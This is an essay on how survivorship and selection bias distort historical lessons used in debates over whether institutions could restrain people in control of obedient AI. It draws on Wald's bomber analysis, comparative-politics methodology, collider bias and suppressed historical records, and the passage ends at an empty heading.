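# Survivorship and selection bias in historical lessons about restraining powerful actors

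## What is the argument from past restraint, and where could it go wrong?

Selection bias and survivorship bias are errors of reasoning from an unrepresentative set of cases. Both matter in the debate over who should control advanced AI, because people on every side appeal to history. Some cite parliaments that restrained kings, or soldiers who refused to fire, while others cite dictators whom nobody stopped. How strongly these examples support a conclusion depends on why people thought of them and on what happened in the cases they didn't think of.

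The argument from past restraint starts from the assumption that developers succeed in building obedient AI, meaning AI that carries out the instructions of its principal (the person or group it answers to) as intended, without refusing because of its own values. Such a system would not plot against anyone on its own account, so the remaining danger is whatever its principal wants from it. People have long dealt with dangerous people through courts, elections, rival factions, and armies that answer to more than one office. Restraint means that an institution or group stops or limits a powerful actor's attempt to gain, keep or abuse power. If institutions and groups like these have usually restrained the powerful, the argument goes, there is some reason to expect them to do so again when the powerful have AI.

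The argument from past restraint relies on an implicit claim about a base rate, which is the share of cases in a given set where an outcome occurred. If institutions stopped 30 of 100 attempts to seize power, the base rate of restraint in that set is 30 percent. People who make the argument rarely give such a number, and instead give examples from which readers form their own estimate.

Selection bias arises when the cases someone examines differ systematically from the cases the conclusion is about. Survivorship bias is a type of selection bias (Plus, *Selection and survivorship bias*) in which an observer sees only the cases that lasted or whose records lasted. *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) gives the example of mutual funds. An average of the returns of funds now on sale leaves out the ones that did badly and closed.

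### Wald's aircraft

The standard illustration comes from the Second World War. The military was inclined to protect the parts of planes that showed the most hits on return, and the statistician Abraham Wald devised methods that allowed for the planes that were missing. Most retellings embellish this. In the popular version, Wald tells American officers to armour the bombers' engines instead, because planes hit there did not come home. Nobody has documented that scene or that recommendation. When Casselman looked for evidence of the story in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, he at first found very little beyond Wald's technical memoranda, which give the military no advice, and two vague remarks in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, who directed the wartime research group at Columbia University where Wald worked. Another statistician then pointed Casselman to a further note by Wallis, which confirms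 both the military's inclination and Wald's work on the missing planes.

*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) works through an invented mission in which 400 planes set out and 359 return with 202 hits between them. The two engines make up 26.9 percent of the plane's surface but have only 19.3 percent of the hits. If bullets land in proportion to area, some engine hits are missing from the sample because the planes that took them did not return. A count of holes alone would favour armouring the fuselage, which has 78 to the engines' 39, because it leaves out those lost planes.

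To turn that shortfall into a probability, Wald first estimated the chance that a plane survives a single hit anywhere. He used the number of planes sent out and the numbers that came back with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on, and got 0.85. To find the chance of surviving a hit on a particular part, he multiplied 0.85 by the part's share of the observed holes and divided by its share of the surface. The result is about 0.61 for the engines (0.85 × 0.193 / 0.269) and 0.95 for the fuselage. In this example, a hit on an engine brings the plane down 39 percent of the time and a hit on the fuselage 5 percent.

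The correction required knowing how many planes had taken off and where bullets tend to land on planes in general, neither of which could be learned from the returning planes. Wald proposed to work out where bullets land from the dispersion of the guns, or by firing dummy bullets and recording the hits. He also showed why this information is necessary. If all the holes on the returning planes are in one area, the enemy may never hit the other area, or every hit there may be fatal. The returning planes would look the same in both cases.

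Someone who reasons from well-known cases of restraint usually has a sample filtered by outcome, like someone who examines only the planes that returned from combat. If most of the famous clashes between parliaments and kings ended well for the parliament, parliaments may tend to win, or the clashes they lost may not have become famous. Adding more famous clashes will not show which explanation is right, because those cases passed through the same filter.

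### Three appeals to history

*Do We Want Obedience or Alignment?* (Millidge, 2025) sets out the argument from past restraint, then argues against it. The argument favors obedient AI because obedience reduces the problem of aligning AI to the problem of aligning humans. That problem is also unsolved, but it is familiar, and laws and customs have handled it "mostly successfully", with some dramatic exceptions. Millidge replies that laws and customs largely work where a malevolent person is much weaker than everyone else combined, because behaving well is then also in that person's interest. They very rarely work once one person holds unassailable power over everybody else, as someone in command of a far superior AI might. Millidge therefore prefers AI that has values of its own, set out in a written constitution.

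The essay names no historical cases for either half of this argument. The optimistic half is probably true of everyday life, where most people obey most laws, but most of those people have little power. Millidge gives a reason not to rely on it. The people who end up running AI companies or governments have come through a contest that rewards ambition and concealment, so they are not a random sample of humanity. Past rulers came through similar contests, so they are a better comparison than ordinary people.

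The pessimistic half has a different problem, which is that people tend to decide whether a ruler was "unassailable" after seeing how his rule ended. They count a ruler who dies in power after forty years as unassailable and one who falls as assailable. Anyone who sorts rulers this way will find that restraint nearly always failed against the unassailable ones, but will learn nothing about whether the next ruler can be restrained. The claim needs a measure of power taken before the confrontation, such as who controlled the army or the revenue. The essay's remark about a bad actor's strength relative to everyone else could be the start of such a measure, but the essay doesn't develop it. S.K., who reposted the essay with a running commentary, agreed that the danger was real and added that activists might fail to prevent it, especially in totalitarian states, but also gave no historical case.

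Andy Hall (2026), in *The Enlightened Absolutists*, does name cases. Hall, a political economist, was responding to the constitution that the AI company Anthropic had published for its model Claude. His complaint was that a document which a company writes, interprets, enforces and can rewrite does nothing to check the company. He takes three principles from history:

- Power must be divided. In the Roman Republic, as the Greek historian Polybius described it, the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could each check the others.
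- Constraints must enforce themselves. Hall follows the political economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast on England after 1688, where the Crown could no longer change taxes or loan terms without Parliament. Parliament undertook to fund the state, and the threat to remove a monarch was credible, so both sides had reason to keep the bargain. Hall finds the same logic in the American founding.
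- Institutions must outlast individuals. Frederick the Great of Prussia was tolerant and well read, but nothing bound his successors to his values, and Napoleon took the Prussian state apart within weeks at Jena and Auerstedt.

So there are three favourable cases of divided power and one unfavourable case of a king without it. Missing are the countries that divided power and came to grief anyway. Poland-Lithuania bound its kings more tightly than England did, and its neighbours, Frederick's Prussia among them, had partitioned it out of existence by 1795. That sits awkwardly with Hall's remark that the countries which shackled their monarchs went on to lead the world. Venice hedged its doge about with councils for centuries and fell to Napoleon in 1797, nine years before Jena, so defeat by Napoleon is poor evidence against absolutism in particular. Several Latin American republics borrowed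 the separation of powers from the United States in the nineteenth century and got military strongmen all the same. None of this refutes the principles. Divided power may well improve the odds of restraint, and the account of England describes a mechanism, which is worth more than a bare example. But four cases that a writer picks knowing how each one ended cannot show how large the improvement is. (Rome's place among the successes also depends on how long a constitution has to last.)

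Hall also draws a pessimistic lesson from history. He writes that the record of technological disasters, from the Challenger space shuttle to the Boeing 737 MAX, is full of employees who saw the problem and whose managers overruled or ignored them. This pattern is to be expected, because investigators look for warnings after a disaster. When engineers succeed in stopping a launch, there is no disaster to investigate, and few people ever hear of it. Nor does anyone investigate the warnings that managers brushed aside and that turned out to be wrong.

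The third writer, Boaz Barak, is friendlier to obedient AI. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), he calls for systems that follow the words and intent of their instructions and report honestly on what they do. Barak works on alignment at OpenAI and expects such systems to be possible at any level of intelligence, but he worries about losing the people they would replace. A government is unlikely to deploy an AI that would leak its secrets, as Edward Snowden did over mass surveillance and Mark Felt, the "Deep Throat" of the Watergate scandal, did over spying on the opposition. Nor would it want one that would refuse to launch a nuclear weapon, as Barak says the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did. Yet he writes that such "disobedient employees" have been essential to protecting humanity. His remedies include keeping humans in the loop for high-stakes decisions and requiring government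 AI to put the constitution and other laws first. Seven months later, in *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), he added that preventing a takeover by humans will depend more on human decisions than on how models behave. His position therefore still depends heavily on the human record of restraint.

Petrov is an odd case to rest the argument from past restraint on. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, describes him as the duty officer at an early-warning station whose sensors reported five American missiles. He judged the alarm false and, against protocol, did not alert his superiors. On that account, he had no weapon he could launch or refuse to launch. He caught a machine's mistake but restrained nobody, since no Soviet leader was using the alarm to gain or abuse power. Whether an obedient AI would have done as well in his place seems to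 depend at least as much on its skill at judging alarms as on its willingness to disobey. The case is also subject to survivorship bias, because if another officer had passed on a false alarm and a nuclear war had followed, there might be few people left to write about obedience.

Snowden and Felt fit the definition of restraint better, because each exposed how officials were using their power. But they are the leakers whose stories got out. The comparison group would have to include employees who knew and kept quiet, leakers whom no newspaper believed, and employees whose disobedience did harm, such as a colonel who joins a coup against an elected government.

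Patel also cites the East German border guards who refused to shoot on the night the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. Since 1961, guards at the same wall had killed people who tried to cross it, most recently in February 1989, and that June Chinese troops fired on crowds in Beijing. Patel may still be right that such refusals have averted some of history's biggest catastrophes, but that wouldn't show how often armed people refuse.

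Studying only famous constitutions suggests that constitutions hold, and studying only famous tyrants creates the opposite bias. Douglas Doane, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that obedience in AI does not help if the principal is a fanatic. He points out that Stalin, Hitler and Mao dismantled the structures that let people push back, and concludes that the world needs a structural constraint on whoever gives the orders. These cases show what can happen, but they are weak evidence of what usually happens, because the three men are famous for having won and for how many people died afterwards. Wolfgang Kapp, who seized Berlin in March 1920 and fled within days in the face of a general strike, is known mainly to specialists. Hitler's own first attempt, in Munich in 1923, ended in police gunfire and a prison sentence. Anyone who samples would-be dictators by fame will therefore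 conclude that almost nobody stops them.

### From an event to a lesson

Fame is only one of the filters that affect which past events become lessons about AI. Cases can drop out or gain undue weight at several stages.

1. A confrontation occurs, or the parties avoid it. A president who expects the courts to win may never defy them, and a court that expects to lose may never rule against the president. Neither shows up as a clash.
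2. Someone wins. The winner often decides who keeps an office, an archive or a life, and so affects what anyone can learn later.
3. Records survive, or they don't. A ruler who crushes an assembly can burn its papers, while officers who quietly talk a colleague out of a coup have good reason to write nothing down. Wald's memoranda had a narrow escape of their own. Military analysts applied Wald's method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars, but the work remained unpublished until 1980. As Casselman tells it, Wallis had come across a box of loose papers while moving house, and the colleague who went through it for him thought only the Wald material worth saving.
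4. A few cases become famous. National founding stories do, and so do mass murders. A minister who drops a bad plan because a committee objected does not.
5. A writer picks among the famous cases, often to illustrate a point already in hand.
6. The writer applies the lesson to a new situation. Past rulers needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers to cooperate, and a principal with obedient AI might need them much less. A perfectly fair sample of past rulers could still mislead on that account.

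These distortions push in different directions. Restraint looks more common than it was when the records of crushed assemblies vanish, but rarer when ambitious people give up in advance because they expect to lose, since the institution that deterred them gets no credit. Wald knew the direction of his error because a fatal hit could only remove holes from the sample. With restraint, the direction is unknown until someone counts, so a reader cannot correct the histories by adjusting the cheerful ones down or the grim ones up. Counting requires a list of confrontations chosen without regard to how they ended, the equivalent of the number of planes that took off. Even that list would miss the confrontations that both sides avoided.

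## What goes wrong when only successes are studied?

Someone who studies only successful restraint can overestimate how often institutions stop powerful people, credit the successes to a feature that the failures also had, or do both. These mistakes come from selecting on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they ended a certain way.

Take an invented set of 100 confrontations between rulers and institutions, some in countries with a free press and some in countries without one.

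| | Restraint succeeded | Restraint failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free press | 16 | 64 | 20% |
| No free press | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| All cases | 20 | 80 | 20% |

A writer who looks only at the 20 successes will find a free press in 16 of them, or 80 percent, and may well conclude that newspapers help to restrain rulers. But 64 of the 80 failures, also 80 percent, had a free press too. Restraint succeeded in a fifth of cases whether or not there was a free press. A pessimist who reads only about the failures will see that most of them had a free press and decide that newspapers are useless. He happens to be right in this set, but the failures alone don't justify his conclusion.

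The successes would look the same if a free press mattered a great deal. If only 24 of the 80 failures had occurred in countries with a free press, the success rate would be 40 percent with a free press (16 of 40) and about 7 percent without one (4 of 60). If 76 of the failures had occurred in such countries, the rates would be 17 percent with a free press (16 of 92) and 50 percent without one (4 of 8), and a free press would appear to reduce the chance of success. Someone who studies only the 20 successes cannot tell which of these three situations is the real one.

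Now suppose that all 20 successes become famous, along with one failure in eight. The famous cases are then 20 successes and 10 failures, so restraint seems to work two-thirds of the time when the true figure is a fifth. But the success rate among these cases is two-thirds both with a free press (16 of 24) and without one (4 of 6), so a reader who greatly overestimates how often restraint works would still correctly conclude that the press made no difference. Conversely, a reader who knows that 20 of the 100 attempts succeeded, but has details only of those 20, has the right frequency and can still get the cause wrong.

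### Three well-known arguments, retested

For a long time, scholars of comparative politics normally chose cases by their outcome. To understand revolutions, for example, they picked a few revolutions and studied them closely. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Geddes retested three influential arguments built this way, each on a wider set of evidence. None of the three is about restraint, but people make the same kind of inference from famous parliaments or famous tyrants.

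Some people argued that repressing organised labour helps poor countries grow. They had mostly studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, all of which grew fast while their governments kept unions weak or under control. They offered plausible reasons, such as foreign investors wanting a quiet workforce or export industries needing cheap and disciplined workers. Geddes used the US State Department's human rights reports to score developing countries from 1 (free unions and regular legal strikes) to 4 (unions banned or wholly controlled, or severe violence against workers), and compared these scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. She left out very small countries, communist ones, rich oil exporters and those that had spent more than a third of the period in civil war. Among the rest, slow-growing countries repressed labour as often as fast-growing ones did.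 Differences in repression accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in growth, and growth tended to be slightly slower where repression was greater.

She also tried East Asia alone. Among seven countries there, repression did go with faster growth and accounted for 56 percent of the variation in it. But choosing cases from that region came close to choosing them by growth, because East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year in this period, against 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa. Someone who draws the history of restraint from England, the Netherlands and the United States makes a similar choice, even if they include confrontations without checking how each one ended.

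Geddes next criticized *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), in which the sociologist Theda Skocpol explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. In Skocpol's account, military pressure from abroad pushes officials to attempt reforms, which the dominant class resists. If that class has its own wealth and a share of political power, its resistance splits the elite. If peasant villages are also close-knit and free of daily supervision by landlords, the peasants use the split to rebel. Skocpol tested the later steps against some countries that had no revolution, such as Prussia and Japan, but she offered no such cases for the first step, the claim that foreign threats had contributed to virtually every revolutionary crisis.

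To test that step, Geddes needed countries with the right kind of elite and village, some threatened and some not. She used nine Spanish-American countries. A country counted as threatened if it lost a war and either was invaded or gave up territory, and she allowed 20 years for a revolution to follow. Seven such defeats led to no revolution, among them Mexico's in 1848 and Paraguay's in 1869. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat. Only Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had a revolution in 1952, fitted the theory.

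The third argument came from the economist Albert Hirschman, who suggested that inflation in Chile let rival groups win sham victories over each other when they might otherwise have fought in earnest, and that after a few rounds they would see this was futile. His figures stopped in 1961, just after a conservative government had brought inflation down from 33 percent in 1959 to 5 percent in 1960 and 10 percent in 1961. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that the groups had learned. The selection bias came from where Hirschman's data ended. Similarly, a historian of the Weimar Republic who stopped in 1928 could have cited the failed coups by Kapp and Hitler as evidence that German institutions held.

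This is unfair to Hirschman, though. Collier and Mahoney (1996) point out in *Insights and Pitfalls* that Geddes's quotation from Hirschman's essay omits a sentence allowing for the opposite outcome, that the groups learn nothing. They add that stopping at an odd moment produces errors in either direction, so it is a risk of error more than a bias in the strict sense.

Geddes cautioned that a comparison of two variables cannot establish that labour repression has no effect on growth, because a third factor may hide the effect. She also acknowledged that a looser measure of threat might put Mexico and Nicaragua in the threatened group, but she expected it to add dozens of threatened years in which no revolution followed as well.

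### A second reading of the revolutions

Fourteen years later, *Quality Meets Quantity* (Sekhon 2004) reexamined her table of revolutions and found that it supported Skocpol's claim, if that claim is read as one about probability. The seven defeats without a revolution show that defeat doesn't always bring revolution, and Mexico and Nicaragua show that revolution can happen without defeat. But foreign threat might still make revolution more likely, and testing that requires comparing how often revolution follows a defeat with how often it happens otherwise.

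The first number comes straight from the table, where one of eight defeats led to a revolution. For the second, Sekhon had to fill in a cell that Geddes had labelled only "all others". He began with the four countries that appear nowhere else in the table (Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras) and divided their history since independence into 20-year blocks. About 34 blocks had neither a defeat nor a revolution. Adding the two revolutions that came without a defeat makes the rate 2 in 36, or 1 in 18. When he counted such blocks for all nine countries, he got about 67, and the rate fell to 1 in 34. On these figures, revolution was roughly two to four times as frequent after a defeat as without one.

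That result is weak because it depends on one case, Bolivia. The Bolivian revolution came 17 years after the defeat, so a limit of 15 years would have left no revolutions in the threatened group. Sekhon says it is unclear how to judge whether the difference is statistically significant. He also notes that weak states may be prone to both invasion and revolution, in which case defeat need not cause revolution. And he agrees with Geddes that Skocpol chose her cases poorly, since she never supplied the numbers the comparison needs.

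His reply is still a useful warning about drawing lessons from failures. The fate of Poland-Lithuania refutes only the claim that divided power always protects a country, which hardly anyone makes. Likewise, one court's failure to stop a dictator is weak evidence that courts are useless. Better evidence would come from comparing how often rulers escaped restraint where courts were strong and where they were weak.

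### Compared with what?

Which failures belong in a comparison depends on what someone wants to explain. Collier and Mahoney use the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's term "contrast space" for the range of alternatives that makes an outcome worth explaining. A historian who asks why the English Parliament prevailed over James II may want to know why this happened in England and not in France, in which case France belongs in the comparison. If the question is why it happened in 1688 and not in 1685, the historian needs the earlier years of the same reign, and France is of little use.

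Alexander George and Richard Smoke studied crises in which American deterrence had broken down. They wanted to explain why it breaks down in different ways, for instance through a sudden seizure in one crisis and a cautious probe in another, and failures were the right cases for that purpose. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal objected that hundreds of pages of failures would leave readers believing that deterrence fails. Collier and Mahoney defend the design because it suited the question George and Smoke were asking, and criticise them only for occasionally treating the same cases as a test of deterrence theory in general. Similarly, a book about how dictators seize power can properly compare slow takeovers with sudden ones, but it cannot show what share of would-be dictators succeed.

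Widening the comparison can also mislead, since the added cases may work differently. Skocpol had limited her theory to wealthy, politically ambitious agrarian states without a colonial past, and had explicitly set aside Mexico, Bolivia and Cuba. All nine countries in Geddes's test had been Spanish colonies. The theory may have failed there because other causes were at work. If so, the test is weak evidence of how selection affected the original study. Collier and Mahoney say that Geddes needed to argue against Skocpol's limits and didn't, though they do not say that those limits were right.

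Collier and Mahoney also object to Geddes's test on labour repression because its result is the opposite of what selection should usually produce. Keeping only the cases with a high outcome should usually weaken the correlation between cause and outcome. A case with little of the cause can pass the threshold only if something else has raised its outcome, so the cases that pass have similar outcomes whether they have much of the cause or little. In Collier and Mahoney's made-up data, a one-point rise in the cause goes with a rise of 0.77 points in the outcome, but only 0.18 points among the cases that score 120 or more on an outcome scale of 200. In Geddes's data, however, the correlation was stronger in fast-growing East Asia than in the wider sample. Collier and Mahoney suspect that much of this difference comes from which countries she included in each group and how she scored Chile and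 Argentina.

Selecting cases by their outcome can hide a real cause as well as suggest a false one, depending partly on the method. A statistician looking at only the five fast growers would see no relationship between repression and growth, and might dismiss repression as a cause. A case-study writer would notice that all five repressed labour, and might conclude that this explained their growth. Neither conclusion would be justified. In the history of restraint, someone who compares successful parliaments only with each other might find that control over taxes made little difference among them, even if it was what distinguished them from the parliaments that lost.

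### What successes alone can teach

In a widely used textbook on research design, Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba advise against studying only cases with the same kind of outcome, because "nothing whatsoever can be learned" that way about the causes of that outcome. Collier and Mahoney think this goes too far, and King, Keohane and Verba soften the advice later in the book.

Close study of a success can reveal a mechanism. A table of 100 confrontations may record that an army refused an order, but someone has to read the letters and memoirs to learn who refused first, what the others expected to happen to them, and whether the ruler had a second unit to send. Geddes agrees that such studies are ideal for working out how events come about and finding causes worth testing.

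Successes alone can also test whether a condition is necessary. In the invented set, four of the 20 successful institutions restrained a ruler without a free press. If the historian classified them correctly, those four cases refute the claim that restraint requires a free press, without any evidence from failures. But a single misclassified case can make a true claim of this kind look false. If all 20 successes had occurred alongside a free press, the claim would have passed the test, but that might mean very little, because all 20 rulers presumably also had a treasury. To find out whether a condition that every success shares is important or trivial, a researcher has to check how many of the failures shared it.

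Studying each success in more detail will not correct a biased estimate of how much a cause matters. Institutions that won against long odds probably had unusual advantages, such as a general who changed sides at the last moment. A historian who studies them closely will correctly identify those advantages, but may then conclude that restraint generally depends on them. Collier and Mahoney warn about this under the heading "complexification based on extreme cases".

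Seawright writes that other scholars have since disputed the criticism from Geddes and from King and his co-authors, and that it no longer gets sustained attention in writing on qualitative methods. Mahoney and Goertz describe qualitative research as focused on cases where the outcome occurred and on necessary and sufficient causes. A list of successes may be enough for some of that work, but not for the argument from past restraint, which is about how likely restraint is.

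### When the filter depends on more than the outcome

In the example of the famous cases, fame depended only on who won, and the comparison between countries with and without a free press survived. That was lucky. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017), in *Collider scope*, describe a common assumption in health research, that selection spoils estimates of how common something is but does little harm to estimates of what goes with what. They argue that it can distort both, because the thing that decides which cases researchers see may be a collider. A collider is a variable that two other variables both influence. In a causal diagram, where each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, two arrows meet at it:

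**free press → historians know of the case ← restraint succeeds**

*Collider bias in economic history research* (Schneider, 2020) explains that a collider does not itself connect the two variables that affect it, but a connection can appear when a researcher looks only at cases with a particular value of the collider. Here, those are the cases that historians know about. If a confrontation became known although no newspaper reported it, something else must have made it known, and a victory is a likely reason. Among known cases, the absence of a free press is therefore a clue that restraint succeeded.

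Suppose that every success in the invented set becomes known, but a failure becomes known only if a free press reported it. The 16 failures in countries without a free press drop out, leaving 84 cases. Among these, restraint succeeded in 16 of the 80 countries with a free press and in all four of the countries without one. A free press now appears to make restraint much less likely to succeed, although it had no effect in the full set. Real archives lose cases less neatly, and a weaker filter would distort the comparison less.

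Researchers are more used to the opposite problem, a common cause, or confounder. Prosperity might produce both newspapers and strong parliaments, for example, so a careful researcher would hold it constant by comparing countries at similar levels of wealth. This removes a false association, whereas holding a collider constant creates one. A researcher cannot tell from the numbers alone whether to hold a variable constant, and has to know or assume what causes what.

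Schneider's examples include a long dispute about height. Economic historians used army records to estimate how tall British and American men were in the nineteenth century, and found average height falling while incomes rose. Some concluded that nutrition had worsened. Howard Bodenhorn and his co-authors proposed instead that taller men earned more in civilian jobs, so as the economy improved they had less reason to enlist, and the army was left with shorter recruits. Other researchers have questioned how large this effect was. Even an experiment that assigned childhood diets at random would not have removed this selection bias, because the men chose whether to enlist after they had grown up.

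Schneider also points out that the outcome is a collider, since the cause under study and all the unmeasured causes affect it. This explains the weakened correlation in Collier and Mahoney's data. It also means that the earlier piece of luck depended on the press having no effect. If, in the same example, restraint were six times as likely with a free press (40 percent against 7), keeping every success and one failure in eight would leave success rates of 84 and 36 percent. A free press would then seem to make restraint only a little more than twice as likely.

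### Countries that are missing from "all country" data

Geddes points out that even studying every existing country may not remove the bias if the failures have already disappeared. She imagines a military innovation in the sixteenth century. Rivals conquer the states that do not adopt it. By the eighteenth century, every surviving state would have the innovation, so a researcher could examine all of them and find no evidence that it had mattered.

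Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2021), argue that a similar bias has affected research on the political resource curse, the theory that oil wealth helps autocrats stay in power. The theory bears directly on restraint because a ruler with oil income does not need to tax his subjects, so they lose one means of bargaining with him, and he can afford to buy off or coerce those who object. Much of the evidence comes from datasets that cover all countries. Waldner and Smith argue that even these datasets can be biased by selection, because oil helped determine which places on the Arabian Peninsula became countries.

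The end of British protection in the Gulf shows how. Nine sheikhdoms negotiated over a federation, on the initiative of Abu Dhabi. Mukoyama (2023), in *Colonial Oil and State-Making*, used archives to show that oil production in the colonial period, together with the protectorate system, led Qatar and Bahrain to reject the federation and become independent separately. An earlier article, *Colonial origins of the resource curse*, finds a similar process in Brunei, where oil and indirect colonial rule helped to create the state, and the way the state came about contributed to its long autocracy. A small protected monarchy without oil was more likely to end up inside a larger state, where it has no row of its own in a dataset. In simplified form, the causal diagram looks like this:

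**oil → becomes a separate country ← protected ruling family → autocracy**

Becoming a separate country is the collider, and a dataset of countries contains only the places that did so. An invented example shows how this can produce a false result. Ten small monarchies, five with oil and five without, would all be autocracies with or without oil. There are also 20 larger states, ten with oil and ten without, and half of each group is autocratic. Among all 30 places, 10 of the 15 with oil are autocracies, and so are 10 of the 15 without it. Larger neighbours then absorb the five small monarchies that have no oil. The autocracy rate is still 67 percent among countries with oil, but it falls to 50 percent (5 of 10) among those without. Oil now seems to favour autocracy, although it did not change any place's form of government.

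When Waldner and Smith correct for this, the effect of oil on the survival of autocracies becomes negligible. They go further in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, a short book published the same year, arguing that any political curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that in recent decades oil may have helped new democracies last in some other regions. They do not deny that oil has political effects, and they acknowledge that most published studies still report a curse.

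The correction is only as convincing as the causal model behind it, as Waldner and Smith say. The archives give good evidence that oil helped Qatar and Bahrain become separate states. But the size of the correction depends on how the sheikhdoms without oil would have governed themselves if they had become countries too, which is much harder to know. It seems safer to conclude that a handful of Gulf monarchies should not be the basis for a general theory about rulers who don't need taxpayers than to conclude that oil makes no difference anywhere.

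Datasets on constitutions can have the same gap. A table of European states that begins in 1800 omits Poland-Lithuania and Venice. If the tight limits on their rulers made conquest more likely, a study of the surviving states would make such limits look safer than they were.

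## Do failed attempts at restraint disappear from the record?

Poland-Lithuania may be missing from a dataset, but historians know it existed. A failed attempt at restraint can vanish more completely if the ruler who defeated it also controlled what people wrote down and kept. If the victors always wrote the histories, as the saying goes, institutions that restrained a ruler would have left proud accounts of doing so, rulers who crushed an institution would have left little trace of it, and restraint would look much more common than it was.

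In *Silencing the Past*, the anthropologist Trouillot (1995) challenges the saying that winners write history by asking what made them win and why their accounts differ. He looks instead at how people produce histories, and finds four moments when silences enter: when someone makes a source, when someone assembles sources into an archive, when a historian retrieves facts for a narrative, and when people decide afterwards what mattered. The moments overlap in practice, but he separates them because different silences need different remedies. Failed attempts at restraint can also drop out of the record at any of these moments, and the remedy depends on which one.

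### Four ways to lose a failure

Some failed attempts at restraint leave no record. Conspirators avoid putting things in writing, and a minister who objects in private and then gives way leaves no trace unless somebody in the room keeps a diary. Fear also silences bystanders. Under China's Qing dynasty, officials could prosecute a writer over a single phrase, and those trials may have kept more books from being written than they caused to be burned. Interviews can recover some of what went unrecorded while the witnesses are alive.

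Someone may also destroy a record. Historians then have to rely mainly on finding a copy in another place, or an account by a foreigner who had no reason to hide the event.

A record may survive where researchers cannot read it. In June 1962, workers at a locomotive factory in Novocherkassk, in the south of the Soviet Union, went on strike over food prices and pay and marched into the city. General Matvei Shaposhnikov refused an order to use his tanks against them. Other troops fired on the crowd and killed 26 people. The authorities secretly buried the bodies in scattered cemeteries and made witnesses sign promises to keep silent. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn described the massacre in a book that appeared abroad in the 1970s, but Soviet newspapers did not report it until the late 1980s. In 1980, a scholar counting soldiers' refusals would almost certainly have missed Shaposhnikov's.

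Finally, the evidence may be open to anyone, but nobody retells the story. Trouillot's example is Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, a former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution. When France sent an army to retake the colony in 1802, the general Henry Christophe went over to the French for some months while Sans Souci fought on. Christophe then changed sides again, and Sans Souci would not accept him as a superior. Christophe invited him to a meeting and had him killed. He later became king and built a palace called Sans-Souci close to the spot, and writers usually connected the name with Frederick the Great's palace at Potsdam. Trouillot needed no new documents to tell the colonel's story. The evidence was already in the sources he was studying, poor as they were, and he rearranged it. (The colonel was a rival commander as much as a check on one, so he is a doubtful case of attempted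 restraint, but a good example of how a defeated man drops out of a story.)

### The scribes of Qi

The best-known scribes to die for keeping a record served in Qi, a state in what is now eastern China. In 548 BC its chief minister, Cui Zhu, had his ruler killed after the ruler had an affair with Cui's wife. The *Zuozhuan*, a commentary on the annals of the neighbouring state of Lu, tells what followed. The grand scribe writes that Cui Zhu murdered his ruler, and Cui kills him. Two of the scribe's younger brothers write the same thing in turn, and Cui kills them too. Another brother writes it again, and Cui gives up. Meanwhile another scribe, who has heard that the grand scribes are all dead, sets out with his bamboo slips to write the sentence himself, but turns back when he learns that it has been recorded.

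The chronicle in which the brothers wrote the five characters that Cui was trying to suppress, one of them a verb for killing a superior, has not survived. In 213 BC the government of China's First Emperor ordered the burning of the chronicles of the states it had conquered, including Qi. The murder is well attested, because the annals of Lu also record it, but the heroism of the scribes is less certain. *The Dzwo Jwan* (another spelling of *Zuozhuan*) traces the commentary that tells their story to Confucian ritual experts in Lu, who spent the fourth century BC expanding the old annals into an interpretation of history with moral lessons. They were writing more than a century after the murder, and a story about scribes who died for one sentence would have suited their purpose well.

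Even if every detail is true, the story cannot show how often scribes defied ministers. If the last brother had written what Cui wanted, the chronicle of Qi would have recorded that the ruler died naturally, and no reader would have noticed anything odd. The scribes also did not restrain Cui in practice. He governed under a new duke he had chosen until a rival destroyed Cui's family two years later.

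### The books of Cremutius Cordus

The Roman senator Cremutius Cordus wrote a history that praised Brutus and Cassius, whose attempt at restraint had failed. They killed Julius Caesar in 44 BC to end his one-man rule, then lost the war against his heirs. Cassius Dio, who wrote his *Roman History* about two centuries after Cordus died, reports that the emperor Augustus had read Cordus's work himself. It contained nothing hostile to Caesar or Augustus, but showed them no unusual respect. In AD 25, under Augustus's successor Tiberius, Cordus stood trial for it before the Senate, then went home and starved himself to death. Officials burned the copies they found in Rome, and local magistrates burned those elsewhere. But his daughter Marcia and others had hidden copies, and when they republished the work, more people wanted to read it because of how he had died.

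Tacitus, in the *Annals*, takes this as a reason to laugh at people who think that power in the present can destroy the memory of later ages, but he was too confident. Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in Rome later in the first century, remarked that the text people were reading lacked the passages that had harmed Cordus. Today only a few fragments survive, in quotations by other authors. The fire failed to destroy the history, but too few people copied it over the following centuries. Livy was on good terms with Augustus, yet 107 of the 142 books of his history are also lost, including the ones on the fall of the Republic. A missing history is therefore weak evidence that anyone suppressed it.

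The motive for the trial is uncertain as well. The classicist Wisse, in *Remembering Cremutius Cordus*, notes that scholars have long read Tacitus's account as a statement about a historian's freedom under a repressive regime. In the speech Tacitus gives him, Cordus claims that his praise of Brutus and Cassius should not have angered the emperor. This seems implausible and has puzzled scholars, though Wisse thinks the preceding passage resolves the difficulty. But the philosopher Seneca, writing to Marcia about fifteen years after the trial, blamed the enmity of Sejanus, the commander of the emperor's guard, whom Cordus had insulted. If Seneca was right, the history was largely a pretext, and the burning is weaker evidence of how Roman emperors treated the memory of the Republic than Tacitus's readers tend to assume.

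### The Guatemalan police archive

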